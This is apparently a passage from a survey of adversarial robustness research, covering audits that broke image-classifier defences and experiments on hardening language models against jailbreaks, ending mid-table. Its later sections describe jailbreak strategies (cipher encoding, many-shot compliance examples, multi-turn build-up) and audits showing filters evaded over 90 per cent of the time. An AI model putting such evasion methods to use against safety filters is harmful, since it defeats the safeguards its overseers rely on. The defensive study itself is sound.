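Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a training method meant to make a network smoother. A network normally converts its class scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. Their method first divides the scores by a constant, the temperature, which makes the probabilities more even. It has four steps:

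1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Record the probabilities it gives for each training image, for example 80 per cent "seven" and 20 per cent "one".
3. Train a second network of the same design to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature.
4. Use the second network at a temperature of 1.

In their tests, the attack success rate fell from 95.89 to 0.45 per cent on MNIST and from 87.89 to 5.11 per cent on CIFAR-10. The gradients the attack used shrank by a factor of up to 10³⁰. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the method also resisted the one-step gradient attack.

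That same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, slightly modified an existing attack and made a distilled network give the wrong answer they had chosen for 96.4 per cent of MNIST images. In a fuller study, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they built three new attacks, one for each of three ways of measuring the change to an image. All three attacks succeeded on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image they were tried on.

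The earlier attacks had failed because of rounding. A network trained at a temperature of 100 learns to produce scores about 100 times larger, to make up for the division by 100. When it then runs at a temperature of 1, those large scores go into softmax undivided. If an ordinary network scores the correct class 4 points above its only rival, the rival's probability is about 0.018. If the gap is 400 points, the probability is about 10⁻¹⁷⁴, and a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds both it and the gradient to zero.

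Multiplying every score by 100 does not move the decision boundary, just as making the linear classifier's weights ten times larger did not. The probabilities had become flat around each image, but the scores they were computed from had become steeper roughly in proportion to their size. Papernot and colleagues had in effect measured the smoothness of the probabilities, which gave no protection.

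With the original attack on MNIST, the success rate fell from 91 per cent at a distillation temperature of 1 to 24 per cent at 5 and 0.5 per cent at 100, so the defence seemed to strengthen steadily. Carlini and Wagner, however, found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the temperature and the size of the change needed to fool the network. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 change needed to produce a randomly chosen wrong answer did rise with distillation, from 0.33 to 0.60, but this is a far smaller improvement than the fall in attack success had suggested.

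### The traces that detectors looked for

Carlini and Wagner next audited ten detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. Six did much worse than their designers had reported, even when the attacker did not know a detector was present. Against an attacker who knew everything about the detector, five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

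One detector looked for changes in directions along which natural images hardly vary. On MNIST, these directions mostly correspond to pixels at the border, which are almost always black in a genuine digit but slightly lighter after an attack. An attacker can avoid detection by leaving the border unchanged. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no blank border, the auditors could not distinguish adversarial images from natural ones. Another detector flagged images whose internal features were unlike those of the training data. On CIFAR-10, 80 per cent of the adversarial images were more typical by this measure than the originals.

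A third design added a small network, the detector, that examined the classifier's internal signals. It caught 99 per cent of simple attacks. Against a stronger attack not designed to evade it, the best version the auditors could train caught 81 per cent but also flagged 28 per cent of natural images. When the auditors aimed the attack at both the classifier and the detector, it evaded both with an average change only 34 per cent larger than it needed without the detector.

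The most successful detector ran the network 30 times with randomly chosen parts switched off and rejected the image if the answers varied too much. It caught 60 per cent of the altered images in Carlini and Wagner's first attack. They then looked for changes that fooled many randomly reduced versions of the network at once, and this succeeded 98 per cent of the time, so relying on the first attack alone would have led them to greatly overestimate the detector. On CIFAR-10, the second attack needed changes about five times as large as those needed to fool an undefended network, although they were still imperceptible. Carlini and Wagner considered this detector the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken.

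### Steps, randomness and long computations

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the nine defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose designers claimed robustness against a fully informed attacker but offered no proof. Seven of the nine relied on gradient masking, and the auditors defeated six of those completely and the other partly.

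Some of these defences contained steps like those in the rounded mail filter. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and a small change has no effect unless it crosses a threshold. Combined with adversarial training, it appeared to give 80 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255. To attack it, Athalye and colleagues replaced each step with a smooth ramp when calculating the slope and ran the real network for everything else. Accuracy fell to 30 per cent, below the roughly 50 per cent that adversarial training achieved by itself.

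Other defences relied on randomness. One enlarged each picture by a random amount and added a border of random widths, so the slope computed for one set of choices did not reliably apply to the next. Its designers tested an attack that covered a few fixed choices, which reduced accuracy on ImageNet to 32.8 per cent, and wrote that covering many more was computationally impossible. The auditors averaged the slope over random samples of the choices and reduced accuracy to zero.

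Long computations can also make the slope vanish. PixelDefend uses a generative model, a network that has learned what natural images look like, to make each picture more typical before classifying it. The change is small, so the auditors calculated the slope as if this step left the picture unchanged. Their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a reported 46 per cent to 9 per cent.

The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which replaces each MNIST image with the closest one its image generator can produce. The auditors found adversarial images that the generator could produce, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. The real version's search for the closest image is imprecise and sometimes disturbs the attacker's changes, so the attack worked only 45 per cent of the time.

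The remaining two defences were both forms of adversarial training, and neither masked its gradients. The auditors could not refute the claims made for either. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 47 per cent accuracy. The claims for the other, a variant trained partly on attacks prepared against an earlier network, were modest, at 16 per cent accuracy with about half the budget.

Athalye and colleagues also listed signs of gradient masking in published results. A defence shows them if a one-step attack beats a many-step one, if an attacker who cannot see inside the model does better than one who can, or if an attack that can change the input without limit fails to bring accuracy down to zero. The original results for thermometer encoding showed the second sign, because attacks transferred from another network reduced accuracy to 67 per cent while the supposedly stronger white-box attack left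 it at 80.

### Adaptive attacks that fell short

By 2020, designers of nearly all new defences were testing them with adaptive attacks, which almost nobody had done in 2017. But when Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) audited thirteen defences from three leading conferences for *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, they found all of them substantially less robust than claimed, using only well-known techniques. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, for six of the thirteen. The budget is about 8/255, except for the diverse ensemble, where it is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

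| Defence | Before the audit | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 50.0 | 0.16 |
| Error-correcting codes | 57 | under 5 |
| Diverse ensemble | 48.4 | 0 |
| Mixup inference | about 57 | 43.9 |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | about 50 | 32 |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 55 | 37 |

k-Winners-Take-All masks gradients on purpose. In each layer, it keeps only the largest signals and sets the others to zero, so a tiny change to the input can switch many signals on or off. The loss is then flat in small patches with sudden jumps between them. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the slope over 20,000 random points around each image, which revealed the overall trend across the patches.

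The diverse ensemble, a group of networks trained to disagree about the wrong answers, had no obvious masking, but the attacks in its original evaluation stopped too early. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48 to 26 per cent. Accuracy then fell to 20 per cent with 50 steps and 10 per cent with 250. Repeating the attack three times lowered it to 7 per cent, and adding a different kind of attack, also repeated, lowered it to zero.

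Asymmetrical adversarial training, which trains a separate detector for each class, looked much stronger, and Tramèr and colleagues initially expected it to survive. The designers' own attack wasted part of its perturbation budget by raising the scores of several detectors when it needed to raise only one. A better-aimed attack lowered accuracy to 37 per cent, and doubling its steps and adding restarts lowered it by only about one more percentage point.

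Mixup inference averages the network's answers over blends of the input with other images. The auditors' attack left a network using it with 43.9 per cent robust accuracy. The same network had 42.5 per cent without mixup inference, so nearly all of the robustness came from the network itself.

Several designers had combined their method with adversarial training, hoping to get the benefits of both. For k-Winners-Take-All and ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs them, the combination was weaker than adversarial training alone, as it had been for thermometer encoding. Gradient masking probably weakened the attack used in training, leaving the networks open to stronger attacks.

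### Defences that adapt to each input

Some defences do extra work for each input. They may alter the input to remove an attacker's changes, which researchers call purification, or adjust the network itself. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) audited nine of these defences on CIFAR-10 in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, and also tested the network underneath each one. Five of the defences ran on networks that were already fairly robust. The accuracy figures are percentages at a budget of 8/255.

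| Defence | Reported | Audited | Network alone | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer designed to settle into stable states | 57.76 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2 times |
| Counter-attack on the network's prediction | 65.70 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46 times |
| Anti-adversary | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8 times |
| Purification guided by a detector | 52.65 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40 times |
| Purification guided by image structure | 63.83 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407 times |

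Four of the five defences made the network slightly less robust. The fifth, the anti-adversary, alters each input to make the network more confident in the answer it already gives. This cannot change the answer, so the decision boundary stays where it was, but it flattens the loss that attack algorithms follow, much as distillation does. Croce and colleagues used an attack that needs only the network's final answers, and it worked equally well with and without the defence.

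Some of the reported gains came from how the test software handles failed attacks. Designers had run AutoAttack on the plain network and tested the defended one on the resulting images. But AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails, so when the plain network was already robust, many of the "attacked" images were clean. For the first defence in the table, accuracy fell from 60.9 to 52.2 per cent when the altered images from failed attacks were used instead of the originals.

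The other four defences ran on networks with little or no robustness. Three ended up with between 3.7 and 12.6 per cent accuracy under attack, one of them at a smaller budget. The fourth, which adds noise to the picture and removes it with a generative model, kept 33.7 per cent, compared with zero for the network alone. This is a real gain, but the system took 176 times as long to run and remained well below what adversarial training achieves.

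Later purifiers use diffusion models, image generators that learn to remove noise in many small steps. The designers of one, DiffPure, reported 70.64 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) examined existing tests of such systems and recommended more reliable methods. These systems are hard to test because computing exact gradients through the many steps takes a lot of computation, and *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) adds that the random noise can also mask the gradients.

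*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reports a robust accuracy of 55.96 per cent for DiffPure after computing exact gradients and averaging over the noise. Another purifier, GDMP, fell from a reported 90.10 to 40.97 per cent. In *ADBM* (2024), DiffPure scored between 41 and 46 per cent, depending on how it removed the noise. The settings differ, so the lower figures may not come only from better attacks. Even so, diffusion purifiers seem to retain considerable robustness, about as much as the adversarially trained networks of 2018 and 2019. Adding more noise made DiffPure more robust but less accurate on clean images, as with randomised smoothing.

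### The results by family

The table sorts the 42 defences in the five audits by their main idea. A few could fit in more than one row. It omits DiffPure and GDMP because they came later.

| Family | Audited | Kept the reported robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 2 | 2 |
| Detectors | 15 | 0 |
| Input transformations and purification | 15 | 0 |
| Other changes to the network or its training | 10 | 0 |

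Two successes are a small sample, but other evidence supports them. The public ranking contains many adversarially trained networks whose accuracy has held up, and in the 2022 audit such networks accounted for most of the robustness that remained. They are also easier to test, because ordinary adversarial training adds nothing to the finished network that would obstruct a gradient-based attack. Designers can therefore measure their robustness fairly accurately with standard methods.

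The failure of the detectors fits Tramèr's theorem that detecting adversarial inputs is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly. Most had learned to recognise the products of particular attack algorithms, which left them vulnerable to attackers who changed their methods. Some of the transformations that failed may work better against an attacker who lacks full knowledge of the defence. The designers of one ImageNet defence, which rebuilds pictures from patches of clean ones, told Athalye and colleagues that it might be stronger if the attacker did not know the exact process.

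These results do not show that smoothing defences in general survive audits. Defensive distillation, which was meant to smooth the network, failed. Athalye and colleagues left out two defences with proofs, and none of the audits covered the penalties on slope or curvature discussed earlier. It is useful to distinguish defences that keep the answer stable throughout a region from those that only flatten some quantity at the data points.

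### How auditors choose their targets

Auditors may prefer defences that they expect to break, and an audit that broke nothing would attract less attention. The 40 failures out of 42 therefore cannot be taken as the failure rate of published defences. The 2018 audit comes closest to measuring that rate, because it covered every paper that met a stated rule at a single conference, and seven of its nine defences failed. The auditors of the ten detectors also had little room to choose, because the detectors came from the first seven papers on the subject.

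Tramèr and colleagues had more freedom to choose which defences to attack. They picked defences that illustrated different ideas, and if two seemed likely to fail in the same way, they kept only one. They picked k-Winners-Take-All because it was designed to mask gradients. However, they published the results for every defence they selected, including the one they expected to survive.

How the defences were selected also doesn't affect whether an individual claim is false. Tramèr and colleagues sent their findings to the designers of all thirteen defences, and everyone who replied accepted that the attacks worked. The audited figures may still be too high, because the auditors' aim was to show that the original tests were inadequate, and they often stopped once they had done so.

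### The 2025 audit of language-model defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although the designers of most had reported rates near zero. They still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers, even though a determined one can get past them.

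## Experiments with attacks the defender did not foresee

Attackers don't have to keep to the threat model that a defence's designers chose, although auditors normally do. If a network resists small changes to an image's pixels, an attacker can rotate the image instead. Researchers measure how much protection remains in such cases by training a defence against one kind of attack and testing it against others.

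### A picture moved by one pixel

If a picture of 224 by 224 pixels is white on the left half and black on the right, hardly anyone would notice its contents shifting one pixel to the right. But the shift turns one column of pixels from black to white. Each colour value in that column changes by 255, about 32 times the change of 8 allowed by the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. Even at a softer edge, where neighbouring pixels differ by 80, the change is ten times the budget.

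The shift is also large in the ℓ2 norm. It changes 672 numbers by their full range, which gives it a length of about 26 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. An attack that changes every number in the picture by 8/255 has a length of only about 12.

An ℓ∞ budget large enough to include this shift would also let the attacker replace the picture with any other. The designer instead has to predict a distance measure under which the attacker's changes will be small.

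### Training in one norm and testing in another

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained CIFAR-10 networks against ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255, ℓ1 changes of up to 2000/255, or both. When training against both, each step used whichever attack raised the loss more. The figures are percentages, and the last column gives the share of images that the network still classifies correctly under both attacks.

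| Training | Clean accuracy | Under ℓ∞ attack | Under ℓ1 attack | Under either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| ℓ1 | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| Both | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

Training against ℓ1 attacks gave considerable protection against ℓ∞ attacks, but training against ℓ∞ attacks gave much less protection against ℓ1 attacks. The ℓ∞ network did even worse when attackers could choose between ℓ∞ noise and a small rotation and shift, with its accuracy falling to 8.7 per cent. A network trained only on rotations and shifts had zero accuracy against ℓ∞ noise.

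Tramèr and Boneh also proved that, for some pairs of attacks, no model can resist both. They used Tsipras and colleagues' data, in which a small ℓ∞ change can turn all the weak features against the true class but cannot flip the reliable one. An ℓ1 change of size 2 can flip the reliable feature from +1 to −1 or back, but cannot then also change the weak ones.

Suppose that after an attack, the reliable feature of an input points to class +1 and the weak features point to class −1. The input may have started in class +1 and undergone the ℓ∞ attack, or started in class −1 and undergone the ℓ1 attack. The classifier cannot distinguish these cases, so either answer is wrong in one of them. Its accuracies under the two attacks therefore cannot add up to more than 100 per cent. The classifier that used only the reliable feature, for example, has 95 per cent accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack but 5 per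 cent under the ℓ1 attack. The proof for ℓ∞ noise combined with small rotations and shifts gives nearly the same limit, because moving the reliable feature can hide it among the weak ones.

The conflict was much milder on real photographs. The best network trained against a single attack kept 66.2 per cent accuracy under ℓ1 attack, so a network that lost nothing by covering both attacks could have reached 66.2 per cent under either. The jointly trained network reached 61.1 per cent.

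### The cost of a longer list

On MNIST, defending against several norms at once reduced accuracy far more. Networks trained and tested on a single type of attack kept 91.1 per cent accuracy for ℓ∞, 78.5 per cent for ℓ1 and 71.8 per cent for ℓ2, but a network trained on all three kept only 52.4 per cent when attackers could use any of them.

Gradient masking was partly responsible. The networks learned to resist ℓ∞ attacks by ignoring pixel values below about 0.3. Most pixels in these images are black, so the gradient there is zero and gives a gradient-based ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack no information about which pixels to change. A network trained only on ℓ∞ attacks seemed to keep 78.1 per cent accuracy under a gradient-based ℓ2 attack, but an attack that did not use gradients reduced it to 14.0 per cent. When Tramèr and Boneh included gradient-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks in training, the network again learned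 to mask its gradients, which defeated the training attacks but not stronger ones.

Attackers can also combine methods from the list. One of the CIFAR-10 networks kept 65.7 per cent accuracy when attackers could use either ℓ∞ noise or a rotation and shift. It kept 56.0 per cent when they could mix the two, for example by using half of each budget. On MNIST, mixing lowered accuracy from 83.8 to 62.6 per cent. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise on CIFAR-10 lowered it only from 61.1 to 58.0 per cent.

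Adding attacks to the list also slows training. The computation grows in proportion to the number of attack types, because the defender has to run each attack on each image.

### Benchmarks of unforeseen attacks

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a test from six attacks that defenders were not supposed to train on. Of the four new attacks, one altered the picture's compressed JPEG form and the others covered parts of the picture with fog, snow or a striped texture, all with details adjusted to mislead the network. The other two attacks were warping and ℓ1 noise.

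Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so the experiments compared each network's accuracy under an attack with the best accuracy achieved by training against that same attack. Both accuracies were averaged over six attack strengths. The network's score is its own average divided by the best average, multiplied by 100. For example, a network that averages 30 per cent scores 50 if training against the attack achieves 60 per cent.

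On 100 ImageNet classes, an ordinary network averaged 14.0 against the six unforeseen attacks. ℓ∞ training with a budget of 4/255 raised this average to 42.3. Increasing the budget to 32/255 improved the network's score against ℓ∞ attacks from 72.1 to 88.1, but lowered its average against the unforeseen attacks to 31.8.

ℓ2 training did better, with an average of up to 50.7. Training on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks together took twice the computation and reached only 50.9. Specialists all scored above 80 against their own attacks, so a large gap remained.

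A revised version of the paper by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019, revised 2023) added many more attacks, including wood-grain patterns, coloured polygons and pixelation. Its main score is a network's average accuracy under eight attacks. The figures below are percentages for the full ImageNet set. ViT-base is a transformer, and DINOv2 is a larger transformer trained on a huge collection of unlabelled images.

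| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Under ℓ∞ attack, 4/255 | Unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ2, budget of 5 | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 |
| ViT-base | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | No adversarial training | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 |
| DINOv2 | No adversarial training | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 |

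Adversarial training helped when comparing models with the same network, and ℓ2 training again carried over better to unforeseen attacks than ℓ∞ training. But DINOv2, which had no adversarial training, scored highest, and its clean accuracy was about nine points higher than the robust transformer's.

The two kinds of network resisted different attacks. Under the JPEG attack, the ℓ∞-trained transformer kept 52.6 per cent accuracy and DINOv2 kept 14.3 per cent. DINOv2 did better under the polygon attack, with 46.2 per cent against the transformer's 8.1 per cent. These strengths might complement each other. On CIFAR-10, Kaufmann and colleagues combined ℓ∞ training at 4/255 with PixMix, a way of varying the training images at random. Average accuracy under unforeseen attacks rose from 37.3 to 45.1 per cent, and clean accuracy by about two points.

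### Distances measured by a neural network

If pixel norms are poor measures of how different two pictures look, a designer can replace them. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used a distance called LPIPS, which compares how an image network responds to two pictures:

d(x, z) = ‖φ(x) − φ(z)‖₂

Here φ(x) is the list of the network's internal signals when it processes picture x, rescaled so that no layer dominates. Moving an edge by one pixel may change these signals only slightly, even though it changes the nearby pixels completely.

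To check the measure, they showed people pairs of pictures, each for one second, and asked whether the two were the same. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths, the average LPIPS distance correlated closely (0.94) with how often people saw a difference. They then used LPIPS in adversarial training, with a simulated attacker who could make any change within a fixed LPIPS distance.

The table gives results on 100 ImageNet classes, as percentages. The attacks were set to strengths that people noticed about equally often, and the perceptually trained network was not trained on any of the five attacks.

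| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | JPEG | Warping | Recolouring | Any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 |
| ℓ2 | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 |
| JPEG | 84.8 | 13.7 | 1.8 | 74.8 | 0.3 | 21.0 | 0.1 |
| Warping | 77.1 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 65.3 | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| Recolouring | 90.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 69.3 | 0.0 |
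| Perceptual | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 |

Perceptual training did worse against each attack than the specialist for that attack, but it was the only method that gave substantial protection against all five. Its accuracy on clean inputs was 16.5 points below that of ordinary training.

On CIFAR-10, the same researchers compared it with training on the test attacks themselves and with manifold regularisation, a smoothing penalty that uses no simulated attacks. The third column covers ℓ∞, ℓ2, warping and recolouring attacks. The last column shows accuracy under an attack designed to be as strong as possible within a fixed LPIPS distance.

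| Training | Clean accuracy | Any of the four attacks | Perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 86.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| ℓ2 | 85.0 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| All four, using the most damaging | 84.0 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
| Manifold regularisation | 72.1 | 21.2 | 9.1 |
| Perceptual, distance from the network itself | 82.4 | 21.9 | 2.1 |
| Perceptual, distance from a separate network | 71.6 | 27.8 | 9.8 |

One version of perceptual training matched a defence trained on all four attacks, with nearly the same clean accuracy and a quarter of the training time. The regularised network, which was trained on none of the four, also matched that defence against them, but its clean accuracy was 12 points lower.

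The last column shows that none of these networks is close to being stable throughout the perceptual region. On the ImageNet classes, the most robust network was only 2.4 per cent accurate under the perceptual attack. Perceptual training therefore gave protection against several familiar attacks but did not secure the region it was meant to cover, which does not include visible stickers.

Perceptual training's advantage over norm-based training also looked smaller on attacks that other researchers had chosen. Perceptual training averaged 46.4 per cent over the five attacks in the ImageNet table, about seven points above ℓ2 training's 39.5 per cent. Kaufmann and colleagues used 100 ImageNet classes and their own eight attacks, and measured 26.2 per cent for perceptual training and 22.6 per cent for the best norm-trained network. Adding a penalty on variation in the network's high-level features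 raised perceptual training's score to 29.5 per cent.

Average scores can also hide attacks that work almost every time. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) tested 16 defended models against nine attack types at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks in all. Defences had improved on average, but every model did worse than random guessing under the worst attack. This result depends on how strong the strongest settings were, so it does not show that barely visible changes always succeed.

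### Retraining after a new attack appears

A defender can also accept that some attacks will come as a surprise and try to recover quickly. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) studied this approach for image networks in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*. In their set-up, the defender releases a robust network and later learns of new attacks one at a time. After each discovery, the network may have a higher error rate for a limited period, but the rate must then return to a lower level against every attack known so far.

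Training a network from scratch for each new attack would be slow, so the researchers continued training the old one, with 10 passes through the data instead of the original 100. But a network adapting to a new attack can lose its protection against earlier ones.

They showed that the average losses under two attacks, L₁ and L₂, cannot differ by more than

M · average(d₁ + d₂) + D

Here d₁ and d₂ are the furthest that each attack can move the network's class scores from their values on the clean image, M is an upper limit on how fast the loss changes with the scores, and D accounts for the sample size. The bound holds because neither attack can change the loss on an image by more than M times the distance it moves the scores. The bound suggests adding a penalty on that distance, similar to the one in TRADES, both in the original training and in each update.

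Before a new attack appears, the defender can measure and penalise the distance only for known attacks, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the distance for the new one will shrink too. In experiments, however, the penalty improved resistance to attacks the network had not yet seen. In a sequence of attacks that included ℓ2, warping and recolouring, it raised accuracy against the worst of those three by 5.48 per cent. A penalty based on random noise, which takes less computation, helped prepare the network for new attacks, but the full penalty was needed to preserve old protection during updates.

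Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, applied the same idea to jailbreaks. Their most successful method has four steps:

1. Find a successful jailbreak by checking the model's answers after it has sent them.
2. Have another language model write variants in the same style that ask for other harmful things, up to 1,000 for each jailbreak strategy.
3. Retrain a filter, which checks requests before the main model answers them, on these variants and on harmless requests.
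4. Set the filter's threshold so that it blocks about as many harmless requests as before.

The experiments covered six attack strategies on three language models. One strategy writes the request in code, another fills the prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests, and a third leads up to the request over several turns. After the filter had adapted to one example of each strategy, the attack success rate fell by 99.6 per cent for similar attacks and by 93.6 per cent for altered versions. A success rate of 50 per cent, for example, would fall to 0.2 and 3.2 per cent respectively. The false-refusal rate rose only slightly.

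Training on 1,000 generated variants per strategy reduced the average success rate across both kinds of attack to about 1.3 per cent, compared with about 12 per cent when the training set contained only the original examples, repeated to make it the same size. Another method, which wrote text-matching rules from the examples, also worked well on similar attacks but lost much more of its effectiveness on altered ones.

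However, the altered attacks were fairly similar to ones the filter had seen. For instance, it had seen requests written in a simple letter-substitution cipher or as numerical character codes, and the altered version used Morse code. The experiment did not hold out a whole strategy, so it did not measure how well the filter handles a new, seventh one. Peng and colleagues also did not test attackers who know how the filter adapts, which they left to future research.

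Rapid response cannot undo the harm from the first successful attacks, so an update the next day comes too late if a single answer is enough to do serious damage. It suits attacks that must succeed many times to do that much damage, provided the developer notices them early.

### How quickly protection fades

Laidlaw and colleagues' ImageNet results allow the most direct comparison, because the five attacks were about equally noticeable. The network trained against recolouring was 69.3 per cent accurate under that attack but averaged 0.1 per cent under the other four. Accuracy fell from 65.3 to 2.6 per cent for the network trained against warping, from 74.8 to 9.2 for the JPEG network and from 55.7 to 14.2 for the ℓ∞ network. The ℓ2 network's accuracy fell only from 41.0 to 39.2 per cent.

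That last result partly reflects a low starting point, because ℓ2 attacks were the most damaging of the five at a given level of visibility. But ℓ2 training also carried over better than ℓ∞ training in both versions of the unforeseen-attack benchmark. Protection therefore seems to last longer when the training region is broad in the ways attackers' changes are likely to vary. The ℓ∞ results show that choosing a norm is not enough to achieve this.

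The apparently small fall for filters, from a 99.6 to a 93.6 per cent reduction, isn't comparable with the results for image defences. The image attackers could use the defended network's gradients to look for weaknesses, and they used kinds of change quite different from those the defender expected. The jailbreak tests used new versions of known strategies and included no attackers who understood how the filter adapts.

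The image benchmarks cannot provide the missing comparison either, because neither RobustBench nor the benchmark by Kaufmann and colleagues gives credit for rejecting an altered picture. A fair test would give both families of defence the same task, hold out entire kinds of attack, and let the attackers adjust to each defence. The existing evidence favours broad training regions over narrow ones for image classifiers, but it is too limited to show whether a smoothing defence or a frequently updated filter loses its protection faster.

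## Experiments on hardening language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. No token lies halfway between "cat" and "dog", so text cannot be changed slightly in the way a pixel can. Designers have adapted smoothing to language models in two ways. Some run the model on many altered copies of the text and combine the outputs. Others apply smoothing to the lists of numbers into which the model converts the text, because those numbers can be changed by small amounts.

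The main experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and most tested small models against attacks that did not adapt to the defence. Later tests have led to considerably different conclusions.

### Voting over altered copies

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, adapted randomised smoothing to prompts. Some automated attacks add a string of mostly meaningless characters to a harmful request, and these attacks often fail if a few of the characters change. The defence has four steps:

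1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly change q per cent of the characters in each.
2. Have the model answer every copy.
3. Judge whether each answer is harmful and take a majority vote.
4. Return one of the answers that agree with the majority.

"SmoothLLM: Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks" tested its defence on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, using a jailbreaking attack called GCG. Without the defence, the attack succeeded 98 per cent of the time on Vicuna and 51 per cent on Llama 2. When the defence used eight or more altered copies of each prompt, both rates fell below 1 per cent. Even two copies, with 10 per cent of the characters replaced, reduced them to 13.9 and 3.1 per cent.

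Voting helps only if random changes usually break the attack. Suppose each altered copy has an independent chance α of breaking it, and the defence succeeds when at least half the copies break it. With ten copies, the defence succeeds 99.4 per cent of the time if α = 0.8, but only 37 per cent of the time if α = 0.4, slightly less often than a single altered copy would. Robey and colleagues calculate α by assuming that an attack fails whenever at least k of its added characters change. Their guarantee therefore covers only attacks with that weakness, and in this respect the method resembles an anticipation defence. Cohen and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, covers every change within a radius.

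SmoothLLM did less well against PAIR, an attack whose prompts read like ordinary language. PAIR's success rate fell by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5 but only by about half on Vicuna and GPT-4. An adaptive version of GCG was no stronger than the original, but its designers optimised it against a simplified stand-in for the defence. Audits of image defences found that such tests are often inadequate. Robey and colleagues called their results the state of the art in the preprint, but refer only to "improved robustness" in the 2025 journal version.

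The random changes also make harmless prompts harder to read. With 20 copies and 5 per cent of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7 to 70.3 per cent. A variant that answers the original prompt when the vote finds no harm followed instructions as well as the undefended model.

Ji, Hou and colleagues replaced random typing errors with rewrites that keep the meaning in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024). Using three models and three attacks, they reported the best balance of robustness and ability among the defences they compared. But a harmful request remains harmful when it is rewritten faithfully. In a simpler test without voting, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji had another model paraphrase each prompt once in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models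 under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026). The success rate of a fixed set of harmful requests fell only from 34.0 to 31.3 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B, and from 21.7 to 13.7 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B.

### Certificates from shortened prompts

If an attacker has added tokens to a harmful request, deleting those tokens restores the original. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) bases a safety certificate on this fact. Its procedure, erase-and-check, runs a safety filter on the received prompt and on many shortened versions of it, and treats the prompt as harmful if the filter flags any of them.

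If the filter flags a request P and an attacker adds up to d tokens to the end, the procedure still flags the altered request, because it checks P itself when it has deleted exactly the added tokens. This holds whatever the added tokens are, so the certified detection rate is the filter's detection rate on unaltered harmful prompts. That rate was 92 per cent on 520 AdvBench prompts with Llama 2 as the filter, and 100 per cent on 120 test prompts with DistilBERT, a much smaller model trained for the task. Without the procedure, an attack that added only 12 tokens made the DistilBERT filter miss every harmful prompt.

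The number of filter runs depends on where the attacker may add tokens. These are the counts for a received prompt of 40 tokens:

| Permitted additions | Most tokens added | Filter runs |
|---|---|---|
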